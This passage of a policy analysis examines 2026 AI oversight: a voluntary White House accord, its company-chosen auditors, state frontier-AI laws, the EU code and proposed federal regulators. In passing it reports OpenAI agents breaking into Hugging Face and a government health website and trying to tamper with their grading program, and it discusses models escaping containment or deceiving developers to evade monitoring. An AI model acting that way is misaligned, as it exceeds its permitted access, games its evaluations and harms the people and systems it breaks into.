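The companies write the rules. "Minimum internal standards" most naturally means that each company sets its own. The six also agreed to coordinate through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon also belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord, so they could help shape standards that they have not promised to follow.

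The companies will probably choose their testers as well. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord does not specify who picks the auditor or which standards the auditor applies, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for no common, government-appointed auditor. By default, the company paying for the audit chooses the auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did.

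Some auditors are unhappy with this too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai's firm sells this kind of audit, and established firms often gain from rules about who may compete with them. The point about undercutting is still sound, because a thorough audit costs more and is more likely to embarrass the client.

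If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company decides what to do. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the fault, but none of the four layers requires the company to delay a release until then. Nobody can punish a company for breaching the accord itself. The FTC might act against a company that deceived customers about its audits, and investors could sue over a false statement in a prospectus. These risks give a company a reason to tell the truth about its audits or to avoid mentioning them.

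A company could easily keep the findings to itself, since the reports go to the board committee and the four layers entitle neither the public nor the government to a copy. Yet the signatories expect these checks to give the public confidence. The accord is weaker on disclosure than the 2023 White House commitments, which included public reporting, and weaker than the terms on which METR now works at Anthropic. It is stronger than the 2023 commitments in one important way, because an outsider checks the company's work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He is right about the text, although a company could choose to define them broadly.

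### Why Meta and Nvidia could sign

Zuckerberg and Huang oppose common safety standards under a single body, but both signed the accord. Its wording largely explains why. It starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is almost exactly Zuckerberg's position. None of the four layers has one company review another, although Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore could not judge a Meta model under the accord, whereas the Standards Authority would write rules that could later apply to Meta.

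Zuckerberg also called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, which is harder to reconcile with his refusal. He may have meant standards that companies discuss together and then apply to themselves. The Forum, which Meta already belongs to, could produce such standards.

The signatories may also have had a political motive. Earlier that day Trump had promised not to support calls for "guardrails" on AI, and a company that wanted him to keep that promise had good reason to help him show that self-policing works. Huang and Zuckerberg had reportedly helped defeat the plan for a public-private body by opposing it openly, and the accord gave them a much lighter alternative.

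Basu reported that Amodei, who wants regulation, called the accord only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it "a start", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. David Sacks, by contrast, announced that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. All three men welcomed the accord, so it probably leaves out most of what they disagree about.

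### Who was not in the room

In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and Amazon makes the best American open-weight model. Cohere did not sign either, nor did any Chinese developer. Open-weight development still had some representation, since Meta and Nvidia have both published model weights.

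The accord does not bind the absent companies, so for now it cannot raise their costs directly. That could change if Congress turned the signatories' standards into law, because developers who had no part in the meetings would then have to follow rules that six large companies drafted. For open-weight developers, the hardest duty would be monitoring models during deployment.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. The risk looks modest unless the six companies begin to discuss when to release models. The president's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law, and Ferguson's attendance at the December meeting would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

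### Paris and Dumfries House

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the White House accord.

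The shared alerts are a useful addition, because the accord's four layers keep reports of problems inside the company. If a model escapes from one lab's test environment, an alert lets the other labs check theirs for the same gap. But the words "where appropriate" let a company decide against outside testing, while the accord at least has each company hire an auditor by a fixed date.

The Dumfries House Principles are less demanding. King Charles launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, at a reception attended by executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", The National reported. That principle touches on who should pay when something goes wrong, which the accord's four layers do not. But the principles aren't meant to shape future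 regulation, and attending the reception did not commit the companies to anything. Demis Hassabis, the plan's most prominent backer in the industry, praised the principles for beginning to address questions "that cannot be left to technologists alone". A set of principles can do that much, and the British government is separately seeking a coalition of countries to regulate AI.

### Quick promises and claims of oversight

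Speed is the main argument for brokered pledges. If the companies meet their first deadline, all six will have an external auditor about three months after signing. A statute would almost certainly have taken longer, and Congress was at an impasse. The National Law Review adds that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, while independent testing of a company's own controls is familiar in banking and health care. The accord lets auditors change their methods as models change.

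The claim that pledges bring in reluctant companies needs more qualification, because five of the six signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, had already signed the 2023 commitments, and only xAI had not. The accord therefore mainly adds a new duty for companies that were already willing to make promises. That duty is not very new for Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already working with outside evaluators. It could matter more at Meta and xAI, which received lower grades from the Future of Life Institute.

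Critics worry that officials and companies will treat the promise as oversight. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate. Trump's remarks support Jia's concern. He praised "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, though the third layer of the accord depends on their doing so.

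The accord has probably not displaced a federal law so far, because Trump already opposed one and House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus in Congress as "elusive". The greater danger is that companies will cite the accord when a serious bill comes up, as the California Chamber of Commerce cited the 2023 commitments against SB 1047. But the 2026 signatories conceded in writing that these steps may one day belong in law, and legislators can quote that concession in response.

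Nothing in the accord's four layers prevents a company from answering its critics sooner by publishing its auditor's name, the contract terms and the findings, with narrow redactions for security.

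## Statutes, public regulators and required audits

The White House accord is not legally binding, but most of its signatories have duties under other laws. By December 2026, California and the European Union were already regulating frontier developers, New York and Illinois were about to start, and Australia had announced its own regulator.

### Three state laws

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener proposed a milder alternative. In July 2025 he rewrote another bill, SB 53, to require transparency from frontier developers and protect whistleblowers, leaving out the controversial liability provisions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bill became law that September. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stronger. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, but the final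 law dropped that ban and closely follows California's. Illinois's SB 315 has the same basic design.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
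| Must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The reporting deadlines apply to a narrow set of incidents. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a theft of model weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

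OpenAI might therefore not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody. OpenAI's agents did try to tamper with the program grading them, so a lawyer could argue that the exception applied. But a duty to report escaped models shouldn't depend on whether that argument succeeds. California's definition is much the same.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's annual audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require that they be read on its premises without note-taking. The auditor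 then reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

These terms are much better than the accord's, which leave the findings inside the company. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term would exclude a firm like Accenture, which helps to sell Anthropic's products. The company also redacts the state's copy of the report, even when officials ask for it. It must justify each redaction and keep the originals for at least five years, so an investigator might obtain them later if officials had a reason to look.

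Illinois charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. FINRA's members also pay for their regulator, but the Illinois developers get no board seats in return.

### Enforcing a framework the company wrote

In all three states the company still writes its own safety framework. The Illinois law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including dangerous capabilities, security and the internal use of models. The law does not set thresholds or forbid any release. A company could set very high thresholds and still comply if it described them clearly.

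Under a statute, breaking the framework becomes illegal. Illinois can fine a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or publishes no framework at all. By contrast, Z.ai risked only a poor grade when it broke its promise to publish one.

A company can still amend its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have allowed Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which dropped its unconditional commitment on risk. A lab could change a threshold, release a model the next week and publish the new framework afterwards, although it would have to summarise its risk assessment at the time of release.

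The law may also discourage precise promises, because the Attorney General can enforce a commitment to "test every model for 40 hours" much more easily than a commitment to "appropriate testing." The fines are probably too small to matter much either way, since a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties. The ban on false statements may matter more, because a finding that a lab lied about safety would interest its customers and investors.

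### The European code

The European Union lets companies write their frameworks too, but people outside the companies decided what goes in them. The AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms, and a Code of Practice supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and about a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups could comment. The European Commission's AI Office ran the process and published the final text in July 2025. Model developers had separate workshops with the drafters, which some campaigners criticised as privileged access.

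The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They send their framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm; the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify that decision to a regulator.

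Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and France's Mistral had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Cohere's signature is consistent with its complaint about the American labs, because it accepted common rules that its rivals had not written. Meta, which opposes common rules of any kind, must still obey the Act and show the Commission in another way that it complies.

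The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, though withdrawal does little about open weights that people have already downloaded. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the American state penalties.

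### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI developers, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents infiltrated a government health website, and the government called the company's disclosure inadequate. Developers would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and follow updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

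The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover, how large the penalties would be or when it would take effect. It has agreed to explore limits on how officials may use what a company discloses about an incident. Such limits could encourage companies to report early, much as confidentiality helped INPO's nuclear inspectors. Depending on how they are drafted, they could also let a company shield itself from punishment by confessing first.

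### From disclosure to permission

Several American proposals would give a public authority the power to stop a model's release. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) defended the earlier transparency laws, which Anthropic had supported, as right for their time. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. He thought the risks were clear enough by 2026 to justify a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

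Under his plan, developers would have to submit models above a computing threshold to outside tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Either a public agency or private organisations inspected by the government could run the tests.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with the essay, set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' figure. It would cover companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Unlike the state laws' revenue test, the spending test would reach a rich developer that gives its models away. Fines would rise with global revenue and with each repeat violation.

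The FAA is an imperfect model because a public agency that lacks staff can end up depending on the company it regulates. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Congress had three serious AI bills by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

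Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act stays closest to the state laws. The July version, set out in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have the regulator set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need an annual audit. The largest would also need a licensed private verifier with access to their records at any time. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That is a strange safety test, since a sufficiently profitable model could pass it while endangering people who never use it. But the bill counts a loss of control as an incident even if no one is injured, so it would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

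Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, and would also rely on private verifiers. Schiff co-sponsored the bill for an antitrust waiver, but he does not think cooperation among the labs is enough. In October he said there was "too much of a collective action problem", as MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported.

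The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against government standards, even before internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could limit how fast a developer's models improve. The labs would then need no antitrust waiver to slow down together. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties.

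### Anthropic's draft bill

Stigler's theory of capture was about public agencies, so a law written by legislators can still serve the industry. A useful case is a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could halt a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's, according to CNA's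 *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In June, Anthropic had opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic credit for offering one. He thought it had better rules on auditors' access than the FRONTIER Act but weaker emergency powers, and that it gave the regulator almost no authority to make rules. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the draft as a sign that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about enforcement against everyone.

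Wiener said the draft did too little to protect the public, but David Sacks objected that its lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). That seems unlikely if the bill kept the June framework's limits, since few startups spend $1 billion a year on AI research.

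Two days after the leak, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, promised revisions in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company would rewrite the clause on state laws and look for ways to stop labs shopping for lenient evaluators. He defended requiring the government to meet a meaningful burden of proof before it halts a model, but accepted that the burden must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He pointed out that the damage thresholds came from California law. The draft improved on the state laws in some ways, such as by adding a duty to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, and by letting courts halt a lab's internal use of a model.

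Mowshowitz replied that the break-in at Hugging Face showed that the thresholds were too high. He is right about the threshold for blocking. An escape that caused $10 million in damage might be a sign that a much worse one would follow, but the government could not act without evidence that the worse one was imminent.

Anthropic's draft would have spared most newcomers and mainly protected large developers from their regulator, whereas Stigler expected an industry to seek barriers against newcomers. A company that sincerely wants regulation may still write the burden of proof, the choice of evaluator and the limits on the states in its own favour. The episode also supports public lawmaking to some extent, because critics could read the text and the company had to answer them within days. But they could read it only because someone leaked it. Congress doesn't publish wording that a company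 suggests until a member introduces it in a bill.

### Campaign money and its results

Companies also spend heavily on elections. Meta put $65 million into politics for the 2026 midterms and then took back $25 million, according to a journalist quoted by Mowshowitz. The remaining $40 million is forty times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. A political committee backed by Meta and Google spent $2.4 million on California's legislative races in four days that spring, according to a watchdog's figures in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Another committee, Leading the Future, attacked Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, but a cryptocurrency executive promised $3.5 million to support him.

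The companies and their allies have won some of these fights. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a frontier AI bill resembling SB 53 was "unfixable", and the bill died after clearing a state House committee without dissent. But Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked him to veto it. In 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

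Industry influences public lawmaking too, but several states and two levels of government are harder to control than one board. This is why the dispute over federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, matters so much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but still worse than nothing as written because it would have displaced so many state laws.

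Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum, leaving stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version also let state attorneys general opt in to enforce it, so a developer trying to avoid enforcement would have to persuade more than one government.

The industry replies that a patchwork of state rules is expensive, especially for small firms. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gives the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such conflicts are a real problem for online services generally, but they are a weak objection to frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall only on companies with more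 than $500 million in revenue and are nearly identical from state to state.

### How long the laws took

Legislatures have sometimes moved faster than the labs' defenders suggest. SB 53 took effect less than six months after Wiener rewrote it. By comparison, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry standards body in July 2026, and the labs had announced no charter for one by December. But SB 53 mostly required companies to publish and follow documents that the leading labs already had.

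Laws that require more have taken longer. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), the first bill with the same name as the state's new law, appeared in February 2026, and the audit duty starts 23 months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. Part of that delay came because the Union had to rework the law for generative models, which the CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says it "scrambled" to do.

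In Congress, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026 and introduced its frontier safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. *Congress moves at tech pace* praised this pace as fast for Congress on any subject. By mid-September, eleven other bills from the package had cleared a committee, but none had reached the House floor. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow".

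The November elections improved these bills' prospects, but none is likely to become law soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and hold 56 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto from President Trump would take 67, including at least eleven Republicans.

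Even then, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, its main duties would begin in July 2028, well after the period in which Amodei feared that agents could take over the internet. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Other bills could also start emergency powers early, because halting one dangerous model takes less preparation than building a testing system for all of them.

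A law that is slow to change can also become a lasting obstacle. Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year bar on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by letting the regulator raise the thresholds by rule. The July summary mentions no power to lower them, which the regulator might need if developers learned to train dangerous models more cheaply.

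### Who could run the tests

A regulator that cannot tell which models are dangerous has little use for the power to block them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Congress has never formally authorised it, though the June draft would have done so and allowed it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That annual sum is about half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year in its evaluation partnership with Accenture.

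The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a mandatory review before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. It also makes a good case for public testing. With only about five frontier labs, a government team might be faster and more independent than a private market of assessors built from nothing. Forty evaluators per lab would total 200 people, while FINRA employs about 3,700.

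NetChoice, an industry group, objected to the June draft's licensed auditors because they might expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Public employees doing the testing could leak secrets too, but they would have no other clients and no contract to lose. Supporters of private verifiers answer that competition would help testing keep pace with the technology, which it might, provided that the labs do not choose the verifiers.

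The European AI Office has firmer legal powers than CAISI but a similar shortage of specialists. The Commission set it up in 2024 with plans for about 140 staff, many of whom would do work other than testing frontier models. The Office can appoint outside experts, which helps, but there are few of them, and the labs are hiring from the same pool.

### The fear of political blocking

Some people who want a regulator worry that a president could misuse it, and events in 2026 gave them reason to. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. That spring the White House asked the company not to give more customers access to its Mythos model, apparently because of concerns about hacking and computing capacity. No law authorised the request, but Anthropic could not easily refuse. Transformer reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the result "an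 informal, highly improvised licensing regime". In the same week the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". The forced shutdown of Anthropic's models followed in June. These events don't prove that the government acted out of hostility, but without a published standard for its decisions, no one could rule it out.

The proposals protect developers in different ways. Amodei's plan would limit the blocking power to four named risks and add safeguards against favouritism. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order without going to court first, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic's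 draft would require the government to persuade a judge before it could act.

Bullock acknowledged that distrust of the president is a respectable reason for weaker emergency powers, because those are the easiest to abuse. Mowshowitz argued that a government facing an irreversible catastrophe has to halt the model first and argue later. The FRONTIER Act's sequence seems better on balance. A mistaken provisional order would cost a lab up to 45 days of sales, a serious but recoverable loss, whereas the harm from a mistaken delay might be permanent. The bill is weaker on who holds the power. The Commerce Secretary, who serves the president, would issue the orders and appoint the new regulator, whereas a commission of several members supervises FINRA.

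Both texts also leave gaps that a hostile administration could use. The FRONTIER Act would be the only route for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could avoid it by citing another reason, such as espionage. Anthropic's draft barred other agencies from suspending models, but Cimino said it would not replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. The government used export controls for the June shutdown and would keep that power unless Congress also changed export control law.
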